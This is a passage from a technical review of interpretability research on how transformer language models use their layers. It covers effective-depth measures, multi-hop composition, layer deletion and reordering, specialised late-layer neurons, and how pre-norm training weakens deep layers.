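They applied these measures to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and to versions of them that DeepSeek had trained on long written-out reasoning from its R1 model. If those versions reason better because they compute more deeply at each token, their effective depth should be greater. The table gives the results on GSM8K, with the original model first and the R1-distilled version second.

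| Model | Layers | Cosine changes sign | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28 | 16 / 16 | 22 / 1 | 23 / 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 28 | 11 / 16 | 23 / 24 | 24 / 25 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 30 / 30 | 40 / 39 | 45 / 44 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 46 / 42 | 57 / 55 | 59 / 58 |

The distilled versions show no consistent increase, and at 32 billion parameters all three measures are slightly lower. Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they work through longer texts, not because they compute more deeply at each token. Consistent with this, Csordás and colleagues suggest that written-out reasoning compensates for a lack of composition across layers. The model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in at the first layer.

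The measures differ on how much of a model is effective. For Qwen2.5 32B they give 46, 57 and 59 of 64 layers, so the refining phase ranges from more than a quarter of the stack to less than a tenth. They differ because the cosine describes how a layer acts on the stream, while the other two depend on when the output matrix can decode the prediction. The logit lens may also miss a prediction that has already formed. The divergence measure varies widely between tasks. For the distilled 1.5B model it gives layer 1 on GSM8K, but layers 20 and 24 on the two other tasks that Hu and colleagues tried. They describe their metrics as somewhat unstable, and a figure for effective depth means little without the measure that produced it.

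### Whether harder problems use more layers

Even if most predictions settle early, a model might keep its late layers in reserve for difficult ones. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{l} l\,e_l}{\sum_{m} e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, measured by how much skipping that layer affects later tokens. In a hypothetical model whose four layers have importance 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If a harder problem reversed the order, the score would rise to 3.

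They applied the score to MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and to MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of facts, or "hops". They used 20 random examples at each level, and the score stayed flat across levels on both datasets for the Llama and Qwen3 models they tested.

However, the score counts only effects on later tokens, and the same researchers found that late layers mainly affect the current token. A hard problem could therefore require more from the late layers at the token where the answer appears without changing the score.

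Residual erasure, a test used by Csordás and colleagues, avoids some of this difficulty. It replaces the stream of one token at one layer with an average taken over many texts. If the answer stays the same, the model no longer needs that token's own information above that layer. In a calculation with several steps, the tokens needed for later steps should stay important into higher layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, all tokens in an arithmetic question were equally important until about the middle layer and hardly mattered after that. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but it also showed no sign of useful computation in the second half of the layers. The Qwen3 models used more of their layers, but the number still did not depend on the step. The test does not rule out late computation at the answer's own position, because other tokens may already have passed on the information needed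 there.

Hu and colleagues compared HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, with two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder AIME 2024 competition. In Qwen2.5 32B, the cosine measure gave layers 43, 46 and 46 respectively, and the divergence measure gave 60, 57 and 59. The cosine results suggest slightly deeper processing for mathematics and the divergence results suggest the reverse, so any effect of difficulty is too small for these measures to detect reliably.

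Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, argue that these earlier comparisons defined difficulty vaguely and averaged over many tokens. They instead generated short family stories in which the model must combine 2 to 10 relations. Each story ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the answer is a single token such as "daughter". They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories for each number of relations.

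In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did badly on the task.

Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in a story and patched the original activations back in, layer by layer, to trace when information about that relation reached other tokens. The models generally used more layers for this transfer in longer stories, but the transfer also started earlier in the stack. Models may therefore adapt to difficulty without using their last layers more.

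The last layers did not always improve the answer in these tests. In almost all the models, the probability of family words peaked before the last layer and then dipped. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the 10-hop answers right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last, where it often predicted a line of underscores instead. The stories were not in the chat format this model was trained on, which may explain part of the loss. Curth and colleagues suggest that the final layers may make predictions less overconfident.

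In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded the layer at which each token settled, meaning the first layer where the logit lens came close to the final prediction. They called a token "deep-thinking" if it settled in roughly the last 15% of layers. In one answer from GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model with 36 layers, words such as "and" settled early, while the results after "+" or "=" settled late. Once the number 13 had appeared, later uses of it settled gradually earlier.

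Across eight model variants and four sets of mathematics and science questions, answers with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens tended to be right more often. The average correlation was 0.69, compared with −0.59 for answer length. But each correlation was calculated from five groups of answers, and individual values ranged from −0.66 to 0.98, so the average overstates how dependable the relationship is. The correlation also doesn't show that late computation caused the correct answers, since the lens may have missed predictions formed earlier. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers only refine easy predictions, and it shows that an average over tokens can hide large differences between them.

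### Models that learn to use their depth

Training can change the pattern. Csordás and colleagues trained a standard transformer and a MoEUT model from scratch on arithmetic, each with 244 million parameters. MoEUT reuses the same weights at different depths, so an operation learned for the lower layers is also available higher up.

In ordinary language training, a model has to predict every token, including the numbers in a question, which it cannot know in advance. Like the large pretrained models, the standard model left its second half largely unused when it was trained to predict the questions as well as the answers. It used considerably more layers when it was trained to predict only the answers. MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard model in both cases. In all of these models, later steps of a calculation reached higher layers, most clearly in MoEUT.

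On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, leaving out the questions raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63% and the standard model's from 41% to 48%. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a model trained on unpredictable questions has to use capacity to match their probabilities. But they judged depth use by visually inspecting four examples, so the explanation needs a larger test. Next-word prediction also cannot be the whole cause, because *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similar depth inefficiency in models of protein sequences, including some not trained to predict the next item.

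Evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Csordás and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. Its late layers seemed to become more important, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer. Curth and colleagues found a stronger effect when they fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories. Answers to longer stories then emerged at higher layers, especially in the larger models. Their learning rate was ten times as high, however, and the models lost their general language ability. Training only small matrices added to the attention weights preserved that ability but did not delay the answers. Models can evidently learn to use more depth for harder problems, but general language modelling may limit how many layers they can use this way.

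### Where the second step happens

Two-hop questions are the most concrete test of composition, because the second step needs the result of the first. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon, the bridge between the two facts, before it can name Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions and filtered out those that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example by naming Yoko Ono even when prompted only with "The spouse of Imagine is".

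They read the stream with a method called Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from one run into a second prompt and has the model generate a description of what the vector encodes. For questions that the model answered correctly, the average first layers at which they could read each step were as follows.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, at the end of the first hop | Answer, at the last token | MLP output first favours the model's prediction |
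|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 68.0 |

The bridge appears before the answer, which supports composition. Biran and colleagues place the second step in the "mid-upper layers", but in these three models the answer is first readable at 38–42% of the depth. The MLPs in the last fifth of the stack then raise it to the top rank in the vocabulary. On these figures, models do compose facts, mostly in the first half of the stack, which is compatible with the view that later layers refine. The early readings may somewhat overstate how much has been computed by that depth, because the second run can do part of the computation on the vector it receives.

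Upper layers may lack knowledge that a model needs to finish answering a two-step question. Biran and colleagues collected two-step questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts separately. They copied a vector from a higher layer into a lower one and let the model continue from there. Counting a failure as fixed if any pair of layers worked, they fixed between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. A method that had to choose the pair in advance would fix fewer. They attribute the failures to the first step sometimes finishing too late, in layers that no longer have the knowledge needed for the second.

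Models also do some other tasks in steps. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of two-step tasks, such as finding the antonym of "fast" and capitalising it. The logit lens showed "slow" peaking in the middle layers and "Slow" overtaking it a few layers later. When the researchers blocked attention to the examples from an early layer onward, the models often completed only one of the two steps. A second step can therefore happen after the middle of the stack, although capitalising a word the model has already found is close to what others would call refinement.

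Models trained specifically on multi-hop questions divide the steps more clearly by depth. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on questions of one to four hops handle earlier facts in shallower layers and later facts in deeper ones. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge is strongly present by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer begins to rise only after that.

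Ordinary pretrained models may solve longer questions differently. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions that GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. If the model had worked through the facts in order, the answer should have become readable last.

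Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once and that attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant one. This could also explain the flat depth scores on MQuAKE. If a model recalls the answer to a four-hop question without solving each hop in turn, it needs no more layers than it would for a two-hop question, even if it could use more on a problem that required every step.

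## The opposing case: late layers have work of their own, and the spare layers lie in the middle

In the refinement view, roughly the second half of the stack is a single phase. Other researchers divide depth more finely. They argue that the last few layers do specialised work that the rest of the stack does not do, and that the easiest layers to spare are in the middle, meaning anywhere except the few layers at each end.

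### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. They either skipped one layer or swapped it with its neighbour, so that layer 11, for example, ran before layer 10. Without retraining the altered model, they compared its predictions with the original model's on a million tokens of varied text.

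The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in picking the next word. The first layer was an exception in every model. Without it, the model spread its probability over very many words. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding that turns a token's vector into a form the later layers can use. Swapping the last two layers did similarly severe damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

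Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. After a swap, both layers still contribute, although each receives an input it never had in training. Some of their operations may therefore give similar results in either order.

These tests changed only one place at a time, so they don't show that a model can lose all its middle layers. Su and colleagues found that removing nearby layers together did extra harm.

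The MLPs in the second half of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B are specialised, even though removing any one of them usually changes the model's predictions little. Lad and colleagues swapped layers in these models and compared each MLP's output before and after the swap. In the first half of the stack, a moved MLP's output resembled that of the layer it replaced. Past the midpoint, a moved MLP's output mostly stayed the same as in its old position, and was nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs.

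### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that inference passes through four stages, and they looked for evidence of each in 16 models from five families.

In the earliest stage, called detokenization, the early layers have to reassemble long words, such as "refurbishments", from their tokens. These layers attend mostly to the nearest tokens, and attention becomes less local with depth. One attention head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier tokens of a word to its last token, but does not show this pattern on random strings of tokens.

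In the next stage, feature engineering, the model represents what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes were most accurate around the middle of the stack, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. The model therefore seems to represent the meaning before using it to predict the next word. Part of the uncertainty may come from the lens, which is unreliable at intermediate layers in some models.

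From about the midpoint, the lens's predictions become more certain and move towards the final ones. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling, because many neurons seem to contribute overlapping evidence for the same words. To test this, they chose 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL that strongly raise or lower the scores of words ending in "-ing", and trained probes on their activations to predict whether the next token would have that ending. Probes that combined several neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model. The advantage over single neurons is more informative than the comparison with the model, which is weak evidence because only the probes were trained for this yes-or-no question.

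Lad and colleagues call roughly the last tenth of the layers the residual sharpening stage. There, neurons that lower the scores of particular words come to outnumber those that raise them. The MLPs' outputs also have their largest norms near the end. When Lad and colleagues ran a five-layer block in the second half of the model twice, the final predictions became more certain. Benchmark scores rose when the repeated block was at about 80–90% of the depth, so at least some of the added certainty was justified.

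The boundaries between these stages are approximate. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that one layer can take part in several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Gupta and colleagues' contrast between nouns and words such as "the" is one example of tokens following different paths.

### Neurons that raise and lower particular words

The best evidence for specialised late layers comes from single neurons. An active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix shows approximately how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each word in the vocabulary.

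Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, computed these numbers for five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random starting weights. A typical neuron has little effect on the scores of most tokens, but some neurons strongly affect one group of related tokens. Prediction neurons raise the scores of such a group, for example the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a group, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, raising the scores of one part and lowering those of the other. One of these raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest.

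In all five copies, prediction neurons became steadily more common after the midpoint, until at the very end suppression neurons suddenly became much more numerous. This pattern could have been an artifact of GPT-2 using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same result.

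Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular words such as years, are active far more often when the next token is one of those words than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a word is plausible but not certain. Some neurons raise the word's score and others lower it, and if their errors are partly independent, together they could give a better estimate than any one of them.

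By Gurnee and colleagues' main criterion, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium match across copies, meaning that they respond consistently to the same text. Almost all of those in the later layers belong to the types just described. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training. In layers 10 and 11, more than 90% of them kept their counterparts from one checkpoint to the next, while the middle layers were less stable. However, its ablations suggest that the universal neurons in early layers have the greatest influence on the final prediction, perhaps partly because more layers follow them.

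### Changing confidence without changing the top word

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that adds an unusually long vector to the residual stream but has almost no direct effect on any word's score. Training penalises large weights, so the neuron had to be useful in some other way. The researchers named it an entropy neuron, after the measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability.

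In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how entropy neurons operate. In GPT-2 small, these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, which have almost no direct effect on any word's score. The neurons can still affect the scores indirectly, because the final normalisation depends on the length of the whole vector.

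Let $h$ be the final stream and $s(h)$ the number by which normalisation divides it. Leaving out the other details of normalisation, the scores are

$$z = \frac{h\,W^{out}}{s(h)}$$

Suppose that an entropy neuron adds a vector $v$ in one of the ignored directions, so that $v\,W^{out} \approx 0$. The scores become

$$z' = \frac{(h+v)\,W^{out}}{s(h+v)} \approx \frac{s(h)}{s(h+v)}\,z$$

Every score shrinks by the same factor. The ranking of the words stays the same, but the gaps between their scores narrow, so softmax gives less probability to the top word. Raising the "temperature" when sampling text from a model has the same effect.

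For example, suppose the stream has length 3 and the two leading words have scores 2 points apart. If all other words have negligible probability, the top word has a probability of 88%. The neuron then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the stream. The new length is 5, so the scores shrink to three fifths and the gap falls to 1.2. The top word still ranks first, but its probability drops to 77%.

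Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing a neuron's activation at its average, once letting the normalisation scale change in response and once holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions changed the loss by about the same amount. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, holding the scale constant removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

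Entropy neurons seem to protect the model against confident mistakes. In one text, GPT-2 small strongly but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and an entropy neuron limited the resulting loss. The same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a string of 100 tokens, the model became very confident on the second copy. Holding the neuron at its average level from the first copy made the predictions even more concentrated, lowering their entropy by up to 70%. Disabling induction heads near the middle of the stack reduced the neuron's activity, so it apparently responds to a signal from earlier layers that the text is repeating.

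Other last-layer neurons regulate confidence more directly. Stolfo and colleagues call them token frequency neurons, because they move the model's predictions towards or away from each token's frequency in general text. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble these frequencies. One neuron in Pythia 410M moves predictions closer to them by lowering the scores of common words. This works because the model on average predicts common words more often than their frequency warrants.

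An entropy neuron barely affects the ranking of words, so it can matter for text prediction while leaving multiple-choice accuracy nearly unchanged. Some of the rise in perplexity when Men and colleagues deleted the last MLP of Llama 2 7B may therefore come from poorly calibrated confidence. But entropy neurons cannot explain why MMLU scores held up after Gromov and colleagues' simplest cuts, because those cuts left the last layer in place.

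### Rearranging the middle

If the middle layers are so similar that a model can do without some of them, they might also work in a different order. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, mainly on Llama 2 7B and the 24-layer version of BERT. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, where each one adds a few strokes or leaves it unchanged.

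In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the layers fell into four groups by the cosine similarity of their states: the first layer, the next three, a long middle, and the last one or two. In the 7B model, the last group also had two layers. Sun and colleagues kept the layers near both ends in place and, without retraining Llama, altered a stretch around the centre that they widened from a layer or two to nearly the whole stack. The table ranks the changes from most to least harmful for Llama 2 7B, by median score on five tests.

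| Change to the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace every layer with a copy of the centre layer | Scores fall quickly to the level of guessing |
| Skip the layers | Scores decline gradually |
| Give all the layers the same input and average their outputs | Better than skipping; scores decline gradually on every test except GSM8K |
| Run the layers in reverse order | Better than averaging |
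| Run the layers in random order | Better than reverse order |
| Average the outputs and feed the result back in, three rounds in all | Least harmful overall |

Replacing the middle layers with copies of one of them did the most damage, even more than skipping them. Copies should have worked if all the middle layers did the same thing, so the layers perform different operations on states that they can all use. This is compatible with Lad and colleagues' finding that an extra pass through some late layers can help, because they kept every original layer and only added repeats.

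Averaging has a side effect that may explain why repeated rounds help. If $M$ layers all receive the state $h$ and layer $i$ contributes $f_i(h)$, the average output is

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(h)$$

With ten layers, one round adds only a tenth of their combined contribution, so restoring its full size would take about ten rounds. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Part of the damage from a single round may therefore come from weakened contributions rather than the loss of order.

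The harm also depended on the task. Scores fell most steeply on GSM8K's maths problems and ARC's school science questions, and less on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, another test of everyday understanding. Sun and colleagues infer that a single pass through the model includes some reasoning that depends on the order of steps. An example suggests that the GSM8K failures may come from arithmetic errors.

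### Whether the middle is really spare

If easy tokens don't need the middle layers, a model might learn to skip those layers. Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, built a 12-layer model that can do this. Each layer in the first half computes a number for each token, and once the running total reaches 1, the token jumps to the matching point in the second half. For example, a token that leaves after the fourth layer rejoins at the ninth. Later tokens cannot attend to it in the layers it skipped.

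They trained versions of this model on about 10 billion tokens. Without an added penalty to encourage skipping, the models hardly skipped their middle layers at all. With the penalty, they predicted text no better than ordinary models that had fewer layers and needed a similar estimated amount of computation. The models were small, and the gates may not have learned to choose the right tokens, so the result doesn't settle the question for large models. But it does show that being able to remove layers from a trained model doesn't mean the model could have been trained without them.

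Other evidence suggests that models combine the most information in their middle layers. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) distinguish redundant information, which either of two sources provides alone, from synergistic information, which only the two together provide. In the invented example of "proud" and "upset", the both-or-neither rule makes the information purely synergistic, because the two marks together determine which word to favour but either one alone gives no clue.

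Researchers recorded the length of every attention head's output vector as models generated 100-token answers, then estimated the synergy and redundancy between each pair of heads over time. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads near both ends as more redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern in its experts, the alternative MLPs the model chooses among for each token. In Pythia 1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

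The synergistic heads also mattered more in experiments. Switching them off first changed the models' predictions more than switching heads off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on the MATH benchmark more than adding it to a random quarter, and adding it to the most redundant heads did the least harm. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the more synergistic half gave better MATH scores than training the redundant half or a random half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

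Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the middle layers may look redundant in pruning studies only because the tests require little integration of information. Maths tasks are sensitive to rearranged layers, which supports this conclusion. But their measure reduces each head's output to its length, and for most models it leaves out the MLPs, where the known prediction, suppression and entropy neurons are. A low rank for late attention heads is therefore weak evidence about whether late layers as a whole are important. It is compatible with Men and colleagues' finding that deleting the MLP from the last layer of Llama 2 7B did far more harm than deleting the attention.

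### Transformers for tables and 3D scenes

Studying models that do not process language can show whether these patterns come from the transformer design or from the task. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six models that take a table with labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows. It tested them mainly on 49 classification tasks with two possible labels.

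Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, as in language models, while skipping a middle or later one did little or none. The last layer mattered less than it usually does in language models, possibly because these models choose between a few labels rather than scoring tens of thousands of words. Swapping neighbouring layers did more harm than in language models, which suggests that not all transformers tolerate reordering.

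Two of the table models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, were less affected than the others by losing early layers. Both process the data more thoroughly before it reaches the main stack. This supports the idea that early layers matter because they convert the input into a usable form, since they matter less when another component has already done so.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues found versions of the four stages in these models, though prediction ensembling was clear in only two. They trained a model with a single layer that runs up to six times. It had about a fifth of the parameters of a comparable six-layer model and performed almost as well. A single layer run once did much worse. Repeating a layer can therefore work if the model learns to use it that way, which Llama 2 had not done with its copied centre layer. But the model was small and performed worse than the best table models, so it may not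 be possible to save as many parameters in language models.

The results for 3D vision are different. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) studied three models that reconstruct a scene and the camera positions from several images. They made 3,018 shortened models by deleting every possible run of consecutive layers from the part that combines the images, which has 36 or 48 layers. The models could spare a long run of early layers and a shorter run of late ones, but deletions that crossed the layers between these two regions were consistently more harmful. The pattern held for indoor and outdoor scenes, and for both camera positions and 3D shape.

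In these models, a separate image encoder processes each picture before the stack begins, and separate components turn the final states into predictions. Zhang and colleagues left the encoder and these components intact. The "early" layers in their study therefore receive an image that has already been processed, which may be why so many of them are spare. The spare layers do not always lie in the middle, and their position may depend on what the parts before and after the stack do.

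### How far the two views conflict

Much of the apparent conflict over where the spare layers lie comes from different uses of "late" and "middle". In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues' end group contains only the last two of 32 layers. Gromov and colleagues' simple rule removes the layers just before the last one, so a cut of ten takes one layer from that end group and nine from Sun and colleagues' middle group. The two teams can therefore remove mostly the same layers, yet one reports that deep layers are removable and the other that middle layers are.

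The two views also largely agree on how the prediction develops. Prediction ensembling and residual sharpening are both forms of refinement, and Csordás and colleagues' own measurements show contributions growing again in the last few layers. According to the neuron studies, refinement can require specialised components, so a layer that only adjusts the scores or the confidence may still be hard to replace.

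The views could differ over whether late layers depend on each other. If suppression neurons corrected what prediction neurons had just written, skipping a layer of prediction neurons should noticeably change the layers above it. Csordás and colleagues found little such change in Llama 3.1 70B. This result fits a sequence of predictions and corrections less well than it fits Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that many neurons make partly independent estimates. But the neuron studies used much smaller models, and no experiment described here has traced suppression neurons through a model as large as Llama 3.1 70B.

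Findings about the order of the middle layers may also conflict. Sun and colleagues found that maths performance depends on it, while Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half barely build on each other, even in maths problems. These findings can both be true if the steps that need a fixed order take place in the first half. Sun and colleagues changed layers outward from the centre in both directions, so their results cannot show which half caused the drop in maths scores. Rearranging only the layers between the midpoint and the last two would test this. If maths scores still fell sharply, the second half would have to be doing more than refining a prediction in independent steps.

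## The view that weak late layers are a product of training

Deleting or rearranging a trained model's layers shows how the model uses its depth, but not whether a different design or training would change that. Some researchers argue that late layers are weak because of how developers build and train transformers. They mostly blame pre-norm, which lets the residual stream grow with depth.

### How a growing stream dilutes each layer

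*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) models the growth with a simple assumption: each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such vectors are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. After $l$ layers the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{l}$, and the next layer turns it by an angle of

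$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\right)$$

After 4 layers, the stream has a length of 2, and the next contribution turns it by 26.6 degrees. After 64 layers, the length is 8, and a contribution of the same length turns it by only 7.1 degrees. On the scale that Gromov and colleagues use to choose layers for deletion, these angles correspond to distances of 0.15 and 0.04. Block influence, the score that Men and colleagues use, would be about 14 times as high for the earlier layer, even though both layers write the same amount.

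The two contributions also count equally at the output, because the final normalisation divides the whole stream by a single number. The earlier layer has an advantage only in the layers just above it. Its contribution is 45% as long as the stream that the next layer reads, compared with 12% for the later one. A small angle between states therefore cannot show that a late layer does less work, because it may mean only that the stream is long. This could be one reason why Su and colleagues found that cosine distance predicted the damage from deletion poorly.

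Trained models don't follow this example exactly, because layers can learn to write longer vectors. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* points out that, to overwrite the stream after $L$ layers, a layer would need to write a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$. Training penalises large weights, so the extra length probably comes from the learned multipliers in each layer's normalisation. But longer vectors also make the stream grow faster. If every layer added a vector half as long as the stream and at right angles to it, each would turn the stream by 26.6 degrees, but 64 such layers would make it about 1,260 times as long.

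This kind of dilution should also be gradual and steepest near the start, so accumulation alone does not explain the sharp drop in contributions that Csordás and colleagues found near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that pre-norm drives deep layers towards doing nothing. Their derivation starts from a single sublayer, $y = x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$, where $f$ is the attention or the MLP. Its derivative describes how a small change in the input affects the output:

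$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual path, which passes the change on as it is. The second term is the sublayer's response to the change. Normalisation divides $x$ by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so this term shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ keeps growing with depth, the derivative approaches $I$.

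For the whole stack, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the layers. With constants $A$ and $B$ that depend on the network, the effect of the first layer's input on the output is at most

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\| \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

If the variance $\sigma_l^2$ grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that their product stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many layers there are. Sun, Song and colleagues conclude that very deep layers are then nearly identity maps. If the variance grows only linearly, the bound keeps rising with depth.

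The conclusion thus depends on exponential growth, which the paper's own growth formula does not deliver. According to that formula, the variance at layer $l$ is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{l-1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

Sun, Song and colleagues use this formula to place the growth of the variance between linear and exponential. But if the variance grew exponentially, the factors in the formula would approach 1 so fast that their product would stop growing. If the formula is treated as an equality, the variance grows roughly quadratically. The derivation also assumes that states and weights are independent and normally distributed, which training does not preserve. It therefore gives a good reason to expect deep layers to weaken relative to the stream, but doesn't prove that they do almost nothing.

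A layer whose derivative is near the identity can still do useful work. Because of the normalisation, a layer responds to the stream's direction and ignores its length. Turning the stream by 10 degrees therefore changes the layer's contribution by the same amount whether the stream is long or short, though the contribution is smaller relative to a long stream.

### Comparing pre-norm with post-norm

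The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises the stream itself after each addition and so keeps it from growing. If pre-norm causes the weakness, late layers should matter more in post-norm models. Sun, Song and colleagues deleted single layers without retraining. DeepSeek 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 2 13B, all pre-norm models, lost little accuracy on MMLU when the deleted layer came after about the 18th. The 24-layer BERT, a post-norm model, lost much more accuracy on questions about a passage from deleting a late layer than from deleting an early one.

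Sajjad and colleagues found the opposite in the 12-layer version of BERT, but they fine-tuned the model after removing layers. BERT's late layers may therefore be necessary in the trained model but easy to compensate for with fine-tuning. BERT also differs from the other three models in age, size and training task, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

*Mix-LN* (2024) offers a cleaner comparison, between two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differ only in normalisation. With post-norm, the early layers' outputs were the most similar to their inputs, and the late layers' outputs were distinctive. With pre-norm, similarity increased with depth, and removing almost any single layer after the first did negligible harm. However, these models are small, and the harm was measured on school science questions, where models this size score too low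 to fall much further.

*Mix-LN* also offers an explanation based on gradients, the signals used to adjust each layer's weights. At the start of training, post-norm gave the late layers large gradients and the early ones almost none, while under pre-norm the gradients were adequate in early layers and smaller in late ones. Late layers might therefore be weak because they learn less as well as because they are diluted. Early layers that hardly learn are a worse problem, and post-norm models with many layers often fail to train. *Mix-LN* combines the two designs in one model, but when Sun, Song and colleagues trained such models for longer than the original study had, those with 350 million and 1 billion parameters failed to converge.

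### LayerNorm Scaling

The remedy that Sun, Song and colleagues propose keeps pre-norm and multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$:

$$\mathrm{Norm}_l(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$$

They call it LayerNorm Scaling. It adds no parameters and needs no tuning. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance of the last layer's output rose as high as 175 with ordinary pre-norm, but only to about 25 with the scaling. The table gives the perplexity of models they trained with and without LayerNorm Scaling.

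| Model | Training tokens | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style, 130 million parameters | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| Llama-style, 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| Llama-style, 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| Llama-style, 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 billion | 20.62 | 19.57 |

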